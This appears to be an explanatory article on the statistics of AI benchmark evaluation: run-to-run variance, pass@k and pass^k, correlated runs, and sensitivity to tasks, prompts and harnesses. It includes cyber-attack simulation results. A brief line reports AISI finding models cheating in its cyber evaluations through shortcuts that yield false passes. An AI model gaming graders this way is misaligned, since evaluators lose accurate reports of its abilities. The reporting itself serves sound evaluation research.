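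A wrong guess about costs widens the interval only slightly. If tasks were really ten times as expensive, the best number of runs would be about 16, and stopping at five would make the interval 1.3% wider than the minimum. If tasks cost a tenth as much, five runs would be too many, and the interval would be 9% wider than the minimum. The formula, which Zhou and colleagues offer as an illustration, assumes that all tasks cost the same and all runs cost the same, which is rarely true.

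### Two or three runs to measure the variances

Zhou and colleagues conclude that precision is not the main reason to repeat a benchmark like theirs. One run per task is enough to calculate a valid interval for new tasks. But calculating an interval for a rerun, or estimating the most that extra runs could improve precision, requires at least two runs of the same task.

To see how many runs are enough, they estimated the limit from two or three runs on half the problems and compared it with the limit on the other half. The limit is the ratio 1 + W/B, and its median was 1.34. Estimates from two runs were off by about 0.26 on average, and estimates from three runs by 0.18 to 0.25. Even with all five runs on both halves, the average error was 0.16, because the two halves contained different problems. An evaluator can use a pilot of this size to learn that more repetition would be nearly useless,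 or that it might help a lot, but not to get a precise figure.

### Agent and creative tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two runs of one agent on a task from the Django web framework, both at temperature zero. The model's text was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the other passed.

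Researchers ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 set-ups, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The set-ups were every combination of three open-weight models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperatures. Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

The reported pass rates over five attempts for two set-ups imply that the model DeepSWE-preview got the same verdict all five times on 63% of tasks and Devstral-2 on 73%, both below the LeetCode average of 80%. The spread of the ten scores also gives an estimate of W, since the variance of a rerun is W/N. By that calculation, about half of a single run's variance lay within tasks in the median set-up, compared with about a quarter on LeetCode. This estimate is rough, because ten runs measure a spread poorly and a server fault that affected a whole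 run would inflate it.

Scores varied no less at temperature zero than at the recommended setting in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and in four they varied more. Zhou and colleagues expected W to approach zero at temperature zero, which seems wrong for agents. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score on one scaffold from 31% to 20%, the kind of side effect Miller warned about.

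*AgentLens* (2026) reports even less stable results for a coding agent built on GLM-5.1. Over five repeats of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The researchers picked a mid-range model to expose this variation, so a stronger or weaker one would probably vary less.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the variance within and between tasks, with 64 runs per question. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that may need web searches, files and calculations, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. On GAIA's hardest level, 70% of the variance for GPT-4o was within tasks, compared with 37% for GPT-5, so a share measured on one model is a poor guide to its successor. The within-task share is not always smaller for stronger models,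 since on FRAMES GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o but had a larger share.

| Setting | Within-task share of a single run's variance | Most that endless runs could narrow the new-task interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's evenly spread pass rates | 67% | 42% |
| LeetCode, median of 14 models | 26% | 14% |
| SWE-bench Verified, median of 12 set-ups | about 50% | about 30% |
| GAIA, easiest level, GPT-5 | 23% | 12% |
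| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-5 | 37% | 21% |
| GAIA, hardest level, GPT-4o | 70% | 45% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o with search | 26% | 14% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 with search | 50% | 30% |

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 32 runs per question for a stable estimate of these shares, far more than Zhou and colleagues' two or three. Much of the difference arises because Zhou and colleagues subtract W/R from the spread of the task averages to estimate B, while Mustahsan and colleagues use the whole spread. W/R is large when R is small, so leaving it in makes B too high and the within-task share too low. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate of the within-task share for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions rose from 57% with two runs to 70% as they added runs.

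For creative tasks, whether extra runs or extra tasks help more depends on what the evaluator scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Differences between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in the number of ideas.

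Those totals include the differences between models. For a typical single model, run-to-run variation accounts for about 69% of the variance in the number of ideas and about 18% of the variance in their average originality. The ten prompts were all versions of one task, so the experiment can't show how these figures compare with the variance between tasks. Asking about other objects as well, such as bricks and umbrellas, might have lowered both shares.

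### ReasonBENCH's small "repeat effect"

One large experiment appears to show that reruns hardly matter. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten prompting methods on one model, and 12 models with one prompt, running each combination 30 times on six benchmarks. Of the variance in results, the "repeat effect" accounted for 1.2% in the comparison of methods and 0.6% in the comparison of models.

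In this analysis, a repeat effect is how much better or worse a whole run scored than the others on a benchmark. If the seventh run passes Task A and fails Task B, and the eighth does the opposite, the two runs have the same score, so the repeat effect is zero even though the results on both tasks changed. W measures these changes, but the analysis has no separate term for them, so they are included in the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% for methods and 26.7% for models.

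The small repeat effect is therefore expected. The test sets had 50 to 109 tasks, and if results on each task vary independently, only 1% to 2% of the within-task variance will appear as variance between whole runs. Some of the remaining within-task variance may have other causes, such as inconsistent grading by the AI judge on one benchmark, and Potamitis and colleagues leave variance within single problems to future work. Their other results suggest that reruns still differ, since the best prompting method on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, beat the next-best method in only 77% of paired runs.

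### Dividing a budget

To support a benchmark claim, an evaluator needs to pay only for the planned runs that the claim describes. Any further runs would only add to the record.

For a repeated-run claim, the whole budget should go to runs of the listed tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes about 36. Those run counts apply only to the same 500 tasks. If two agents each have a B of 0.11 and their pass rates have a 0.8 correlation, an improvement on new tasks would have to be about 2.6 points or more to have an 80% chance of being detected, even with unlimited runs.

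The runs need not be spread evenly across tasks. A task that the model always passes adds nothing to W, so the evaluator can use a pilot to find the unstable tasks and give them more of the remaining runs. Every task still needs at least one run after the pilot. The final score should be the average of the task averages, so that unstable tasks don't count for more than the others, and it should exclude the pilot runs, so that lucky results there don't bias it.

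For a claim about new tasks, the budget should go on new tasks with one run each, unless adding a task costs more than 2B/W times as much as a run. That threshold is about seven with the LeetCode variances and about two on SWE-bench Verified, where B and W were roughly equal. Above it, the formula for R* gives the number of runs per task. If no more tasks exist, as on GAIA once an evaluator has used all 165 questions, only extra runs can narrow the interval, and the within-task share limits how much they can narrow it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task, which can describe that task closely but give no information about how results differ between tasks.

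The number of tasks needed depends on the score gap the evaluator wants to detect. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, drew small subsets from large benchmarks and checked whether they ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full set. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, no selection method could correctly rank two models 3.5 points apart at least 80% of the time. It often took as many as 250 questions to rank models with similar scores reliably. Random subsets of 500 questions correctly ranked models two points apart more than 90% of the time.

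An evaluator who wants to make both claims can run every task once and then rerun a random half of them once or twice. The evaluator can calculate the interval for new tasks from the first pass and use the reruns to estimate W for the other interval. If the tasks come in groups, the evaluator should add new passages, templates or code repositories before adding more questions from the old ones.

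## What does success over repeated attempts at the same tasks show?

An evaluator who runs each task several times has to combine the results into a single score. The mean over runs is the share of all attempts that passed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The same results can give very different values for these three measures.

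### Mean, pass@k and pass^k

If a model passes a task with probability p and its runs are independent, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the task's pass@k. The probability that all k runs pass, called pass^k, is p^k. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average of its tasks' values, and calculating it requires the pass rate on each task, not just the mean score.

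The evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n runs passed. Putting c/n into the formulas gives a pass@k that is too low on average and a pass^k that is too high, because overestimates and underestimates of p no longer cancel out after they are raised to a power. The unbiased estimator of pass@k for a task is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(n, k) counts every set of k runs that one could pick from the n runs, and C(n − c, k) counts the sets that contain only fails. The estimator is therefore the share of sets with at least one pass. By the same reasoning, the estimator of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Both need at least k runs of each task.

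For example, a model might pass a task in three of ten runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of those runs, and 21 of those sets contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting 30% into the simple formula would give 83%. In the earlier grid of five tasks and four runs, the mean is 70%, pass@4 is 80% (every task except Task 5) and pass^4 is 40% (Tasks 1 and 2).

The mean success rate suits a user who will ask once and use the answer they get. Pass@k suits someone who can easily try many times and can recognise a success, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Without such a check, the user has to pick one of the k answers at random, and it is no more likely to be right than a single attempt. Pass^k suits work that nobody reviews and that must be right every time, such as a customer-service agent's handling of the same kind of refund.

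*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU), warns that the choice between pass@k, the mean and a majority vote over several runs affects what an evaluation measures. It also notes that a pass@k result changes with k, the number of attempts. Readers therefore need to know k to interpret the result.

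Pass@k also magnifies a grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed runs, a model that can't do a task has a 64% chance of at least one false pass in 50 attempts. Models sometimes find shortcuts that produce false passes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Two models that both average 50%

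Two hypothetical models, Steady and Erratic, are tested repeatedly on the same tasks. Steady always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while Erratic solves each task in half of its attempts.

| Runs per task (k) | Steady, pass@k | Erratic, pass@k | Steady, pass^k | Erratic, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 96.9% | 50% | 3.1% |
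| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

Running each task a second time would distinguish these models, because Steady would get the same result on every task and Erratic would get a different result on about half of them. All of Steady's variance is between tasks, while all of Erratic's is between runs of the same task.

A mathematician with a proof checker should prefer Erratic, because it will solve almost every task within ten tries, while Steady will always fail on the same half. Steady is the better choice for unsupervised work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a developer can identify and work around a fixed set of failures, but has nothing specific to fix when failures occur on different tasks each time.

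Pass^k measures how often a model succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, but it is easy to misread as the chance of getting through a day's work without a mistake. If the day brings ten different tasks, drawn at random from a large population, each model has the same 0.1% chance of completing them all at the first try. Steady has an advantage only when the same tasks recur. A company whose customers bring a new problem each time can learn more from the mean.

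Published averages often don't show how consistently a model solves each task. AISI gave models five runs at each of its expert-level hacking exercises, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A model could get that average by solving the same three-quarters or so of the exercises on every run, or by solving each exercise on about three runs in four.

### Accuracy and consistency in the Princeton study

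Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured which of these patterns real agents resemble. They ran each of GAIA's 165 questions and 26 tasks from τ-bench five times, setting the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. In the τ-bench tasks, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The work covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs when Princeton University described it to NIST in March 2026. The later conference version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

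The study uses twelve metrics, which cover consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability and safety. For outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take each task's observed pass rate p̂, calculate (2p̂ − 1)² and average the results over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 for five passes or five fails, 0.36 for four passes and 0.04 for three. Since (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), the metric is a rescaled version of the within-task variance. Steady would score 1, while Erratic would average 0.2 with five runs and approach zero with many.

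Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, so the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k) was clearly higher than the share solved in all k attempts (pass^k). The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in different orders.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The reliability score measures more than agreement between runs. It also includes robustness and calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Calibration improved noticeably. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each.

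Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a problem. But a model that always fails has perfect outcome consistency, as does one that always passes. The mean score limits how inconsistent a model can look, so a model that averages 10% can't have a consistency score below 0.64. Some of the smaller models' consistency may therefore come from failing the same tasks every time. To compare two models fairly, a reader needs the mean or pass^k as well as the consistency score.

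Faulty answer keys can affect these measures too. The 26 τ-bench tasks are those left after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. An agent that solves a task correctly every time will have a pass^k of zero on it if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy in all cases but did not reliably raise consistency.

### Ten attempts at one simulated network

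AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an agent has to carry out a 32-step attack, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. No model had completed the attack before.

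AISI later received a newer version of the model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), this version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

For three completions in ten attempts, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For six in ten, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

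The two intervals overlap a great deal. If chance alone split nine completions between two sets of ten attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. These counts are weak evidence that the newer version is better at this network. AISI's other results strengthen the case for an improvement. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes the early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the later one as much stronger.

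Both intervals apply to further attempts at The Last Ones, not to other networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a single long task, with its 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps don't count as 32 tasks because they form a chain, and an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones.

There is some direct evidence that results differ between networks. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. This shows that a model could complete one small company network three times in ten and still fail on the IT part of another. Because the model got stuck in the IT sections, AISI warns that the failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

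AISI concludes that Mythos Preview "is at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it access to the network. One completion of The Last Ones is enough to support this for that simulation. Applying the conclusion to similar company systems depends on AISI's judgement that the simulation resembles them, which ten attempts can't test. AISI says it can't be sure the model could attack well-defended systems, because its simulations have no active defenders. It also leaves the two simulated networks out of its estimates of the length of cyber tasks models can complete, because two are too few, and cautions against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

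Pass@k measures success for an attacker who can try again, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. Three completions in ten give the 92% estimate of pass@5 calculated above. If the true completion rate is at the bottom of its interval, pass@5 is only 29%, and at the top it is over 99%. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't stop the attacker from trying again. That is true in AISI's simulation, where triggering an alarm has no penalty, but in a defended company the first failure might alert the security team and end the attack.

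### FrontierMath Erdős and the attempt budget

Pass@k is better suited to proofs that a computer can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a separate program checks the result.

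In the official evaluation, five models had one attempt at each conjecture. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets or a different agent set-up.

| | Official evaluation of Astra | All attempts by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | varied, up to 6 |
| Limit per attempt | $300 and 72 hours | varied, often higher |
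| Solved at least once | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Cost of computing | roughly $20,000 | over $220,000 |

Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once in Epoch AI's attempts. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the additional attempts are not a benchmark score. Five out of 68 is also not a pass@k result, because there is no single k. Epoch published the record anyway because a solution to one of these conjectures is of mathematical interest however a model finds it.

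The rise from two to five seems to depend on a higher spending limit for each attempt, as well as on more attempts. The cheapest solutions to the three additional conjectures cost $363, $405 and $617, so across Epoch's attempts, Astra solved only the original two for $300 or less. Chance also played a part, since Astra solved two of the three additional conjectures in only one of three attempts each.

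The $405 solution came from the official evaluation. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the cost at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 could spend more than $545. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded the one solution that had gone over the limit. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra paced its work by an incorrect budget reading. The same run passed at a $500 limit and failed at $300, so a success rate must be reported with the budget per attempt as well as the number of attempts.

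In a similar case from AISI, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in a set of short cyber exercises on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Repeating the runs under the limit would have been a poor way to discover that the model could do this.

Astra's results are closer to Steady's than to Erratic's. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 63 remained unsolved. Of those, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, about three on average. That is too few to rule out a moderate chance of success on any one of them.

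By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The count combines all solvers and all levels of effort, so it doesn't give a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom write more generally that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator" when nobody discloses the failed attempts.

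### When runs are not independent

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k, and the usual interval for a rerun, assume that runs of the same task are independent. Ordinary features of an evaluation can break this assumption.

A provider might save a model's answer and return it whenever an identical request arrives. Ten requests would then return the same answer ten times. The mean would still be right on average, but only as precise as a single run. Every task would show ten passes or ten fails, which would make Erratic look like Steady. The estimate of within-task variance would be zero, pass@k would be too low, and pass^k would be too high.

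Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that caching, or a gradual change in the provider's service, would violate the assumptions behind their LeetCode results. They sent the five runs of each problem as separate requests in one batch and don't know what order the provider processed them in. Their checks could detect an effect tied to a run's label, but not drift over time or a constant link between runs. All five runs got the same verdict on 80% of problems, but if the runs were linked, the models were less consistent than that figure suggests.

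Reading a model's repeated solutions is a simple way to check whether it copied a saved answer. Adamczewski and Bloom compared Astra's solutions and found, on a first inspection, three distinct arguments among six disproofs of one conjecture and three among four proofs of another. Copying a saved answer could not have produced that variety, although two disproofs of a third conjecture were essentially the same.

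Changes on the provider's side can also make runs succeed or fail together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that software bugs, altered settings or lower numerical precision can degrade the model.

Suppose a model passes a task 90% of the time on a service's good days and 10% of the time on its bad days, and the two are equally common. The long-run mean is 50%. For ten independent runs at that rate, pass@10 would be 99.9% and pass^10 would be 0.1%. If all ten runs happen on the same day, the figures are about 83% and 17%. Shared conditions move both measures towards the mean, so retries help less, and ten straight successes are more common, than they would be if the runs were independent.

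They also make the interval for the mean too narrow. With a correlation of 0.2 between ten runs at one task, the design effect is 2.8, so the ten runs estimate the mean about as precisely as three or four independent runs would. An evaluator who makes all ten runs in one afternoon can't detect this correlation. If the evaluator spreads them over several days and records the time and model version of each, they can check whether runs on the same day agree more often than runs on different days.

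An announced change of model is easier to handle, because the evaluator can keep each version's results separate. Combining AISI's two sets of attempts at The Last Ones would give nine completions in 20, or 45%, but this would be an average over two versions of Mythos Preview and may not match the success rate of either.

Shared memory is a different kind of problem because one run directly changes the next. An agent may save notes, or leave files in its working environment, that a later attempt can read. Useful notes raise the chance of success from one attempt to the next, but a wrong idea in them can make every later attempt fail in the same way. The unbiased estimator no longer applies in either case, because it treats every set of k runs as interchangeable, and the last three attempts of ten are not equivalent to the first three. To prevent this, the evaluator can wipe the memory and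 reset the environment before each run. If users will keep the memory switched on, it makes more sense to treat the sequence of attempts as one long run with a larger budget, and to repeat the sequence from a clean start to see how much its result varies.

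## When does a score extend to tasks that were not tested?

Suppose a software company has a log of 40,000 support requests from last year. It draws 300 of them at random, has a model answer them, and finds that 80% of the answers are acceptable. Using the usual formula, the company can estimate that the model's success rate on the whole log would be between about 75% and 85%. It can trust that range because it chose the 300 requests at random.

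The company can describe the population because it can check whether any given request is in the log. It also drew the requests by a known procedure that gave each one the same chance of selection. If it had picked 30 customers at random and taken ten requests from each, the results would have been grouped by customer, and it would have had to treat the customer as the sampling unit. A claim about new tasks needs a describable population, a known way of drawing from it, and a sample size counted in groups wherever tasks come in groups. Without these, the formula still produces an interval, but nobody can say which tasks it applies to.

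### How researchers collect benchmark tasks

Most benchmark builders take the tasks that are easiest to get. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 Python code repositories, which were not chosen at random from the world's software. Evaluators then leave out some of those tasks for technical reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on 484 tasks, and OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477. If a model passes 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it does on the other 23.

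Many benchmark builders also select tasks for difficulty, because a benchmark that current models already pass is of little use to them. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker recalls that making a benchmark on which models initially scored zero used to be almost too easy, and says that it now takes more cleverness.

Keeping only the tasks that a current model failed is a simple way to get a low starting score, but it distorts later results. Erratic, the hypothetical model that passes every task half the time, would score 0% on the tasks it had just failed and about 50% on the same tasks the next day, without any improvement. The filter also favours other models. If two models each pass half of a large pool and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the second will pass 25% of the tasks that the first failed, so it will look far better even though the two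 are equally good on the full pool. The filter defines a population, "problems from this source that Model X failed in March", that hardly anyone wants to know about.

Groups of related tasks can be hard to identify. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, using six statistical descriptions of the abilities behind the scores. Under all six, some questions remained correlated after allowing for ability, so the number of questions overstates the amount of independent evidence. Many of the models are also related, because they are altered copies of a few base models.

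A review of 445 benchmark papers found that nearly all had flaws in their definitions, task selection or statistics, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

### Clark's nouns and verbs

Psychologists were debating this problem in 1973, when Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" and explained it with a thought experiment from a 1964 paper by Coleman. Ball, Chen and Herley retell the thought experiment for readers in AI in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024).

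Suppose an experimenter believes that people type nouns faster than verbs, but there is no difference across the whole language. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of volunteers on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns, because the nouns she picked happened to be easy. A second experimenter picks other words and finds an equally significant advantage for verbs. Each could get the same result again with new volunteers and the same words, but neither has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general.

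In statistics, a factor is fixed if the researcher cares only about the cases tested, and random if those cases stand for a larger set. Both experimenters treated the volunteers as random and the words as fixed, but then drew a conclusion about all words. Extra volunteers would not have helped. If typing times differ between words with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, two lists of 20 words will typically differ by about 16 milliseconds by chance, and a large enough group of volunteers will make that difference look certain. In an AI evaluation, the tasks correspond to the words and repeated runs to the volunteers, so an analyst who pools runs and then draws a conclusion about all tasks makes the mistake Clark described.

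Clark's remedy was to test the difference against the variation between people (a statistic called F₁) and against the variation between words (F₂), and then to combine them:

minF′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ and F₂ are both 6, each is above the usual cut-off of about 4, but minF′ is only 3, so the result is not significant. Forster and Dickinson checked these tests by simulation in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. When words differed little from one another, minF′ was very conservative, so it would miss some real effects.

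Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, acknowledge that Clark changed how the field analysed its data, but argue that many researchers misunderstood him. An experimenter who carefully matches the words in the two conditions, or uses every word in both, removes most of the chance variation that comes from the choice of words, and F₁ may then be enough. Evaluators do something similar when they test two models on the same tasks, although the result still depends partly on which tasks they chose, because some tasks suit one model better than the other.

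### Counting mangoes with GPT-4

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They gave it tasks whose answers a program can check: counting items in a list, finding the largest number or the median, sorting, and long multiplication. They collected about 37,000 responses, usually 500 for each version of a task.

For the counting task, a program made lists by choosing "mango" or "peach" at random for each position. It drew a new list for every trial from about a million possible lists of length 20, so the sampling was better than in almost any benchmark. The researchers then made changes that would hardly matter to a person. They replaced the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", raised the share of mangoes to 70%, and put the list before the question instead of after it.

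| List length | Original version | Other words | 70% mangoes | List before question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

GPT-4 scored 48.2% on mango-and-peach lists of 20 items, with the usual 95% margin of ±4.4 points. That margin is correct for those lists and that prompt wording. It is much too small for GPT-4's ability to count 20 items in general, because another wording raised the score by 28 points and another pair of words lowered it by nearly 19. No standard correction would fix this, because a higher share of mangoes reduced accuracy on lists of up to 20 items and increased it on longer ones.

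Some of the changes are less trivial than others. A list with more mangoes requires a higher count, which might be harder. Changing the wording is the clearest example of a trivial change. Two wordings can show that wording affects accuracy, but they are too few to estimate how much accuracy varies across all possible wordings.

Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower limit on the true error, and that their data do not support a yes or no answer about whether the model can count. Their figures have little bearing on current models, which can write a short program to do the counting. But Ball and colleagues point out that a model with such a tool still has to decide when to use it, and that this decision may also depend on how the question is worded.

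### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has a method, generalizability theory, for cases where several things vary at once. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard account. A pupil's mark on an essay depends on the pupil, the question, the marker and the day. The last three are conditions of measurement, which the theory calls facets. Researchers first vary the facets and estimate how much variance comes from each (a G-study), then use those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be (a D-study). They must also state which facets the conclusion is meant to extend over.

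Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts the method to language models. The facets include the task, the wording of the prompt, and the AI judge that grades the answers. A simplified version of his formula, for N tasks with one run each, divided equally among V wordings, is:

variance of the score = (B + W)/N + P/V

B and W are the between-task and within-task variances, as before, and P is the variance of the average score across wordings. The formula assumes that a given wording shifts the score on every task by the same amount.

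Adding tasks does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from wording. If a model has an average score of 60% and a standard deviation of two points between wordings, testing it on 1,000 tasks with one wording gives a usual interval of ±3.0 points, but the interval for new tasks and new wordings is ±5.0. With 10,000 tasks, the usual interval falls to ±1.0 and the wider one to ±4.0. Dividing the original 1,000 tasks among five wordings reduces the wider interval from ±5.0 to ±3.5 with no extra runs.

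Messing's measurements show that the main source of variance in scores differs between benchmarks. On MMLU, the large multiple-choice test, accuracy under four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Prompt wording contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and differences between questions contributed about 80%. On 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark graded by AI models, wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%, and disagreement between judges over particular answers added 16.7%. Three judges are too few to measure the judges' share precisely, but all the judge-related terms together made up 68% to 83% of the variance whichever judge Messing left out.

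In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the ordinary standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one, so the correct intervals were about 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

### The prompt, the scaffold and the harness

Most evaluators keep the prompt, the software around the model and the scoring method fixed, then describe the result as the model's ability. The experimenters Clark criticized did something similar when they tested a particular set of words and drew conclusions about the language as a whole.

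Changes to prompts are the best studied of these. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos, extra spaces, stray punctuation and irrelevant context, and they had a model paraphrase the questions. In a checked sample, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer. The worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points over six multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-5's by 9.3 points. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These figures are for the worst change of each kind, so a typical change lowers scores less. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum.

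Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to the alterations. Messing's figure for MMLU is much lower, at 2.7%, partly because the two percentages have different denominators. Romanou and colleagues count every question whose grade changes, while Messing uses the average score, where gains on some questions offset losses on others. Messing's wordings were also milder. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so their figure includes ordinary run-to-run variation, and they describe it as an upper bound.

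For agents, the scaffold around the model usually matters more than the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On GPQA-Diamond, where the model only answers questions, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, which was within the noise for a benchmark of 198 questions.

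An even larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the model has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (another word for scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working text. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for like-for-like comparisons between models. Some articles, such as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, list the 99.9% among Astra's results.

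Both ARC-AGI-3 scores are correct, but their average would not be useful, because a user works with a particular harness rather than one drawn at random. It therefore makes more sense to name the harness in the claim than to treat it as random error. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product, such as Claude Code, for finding out how much a model can do.

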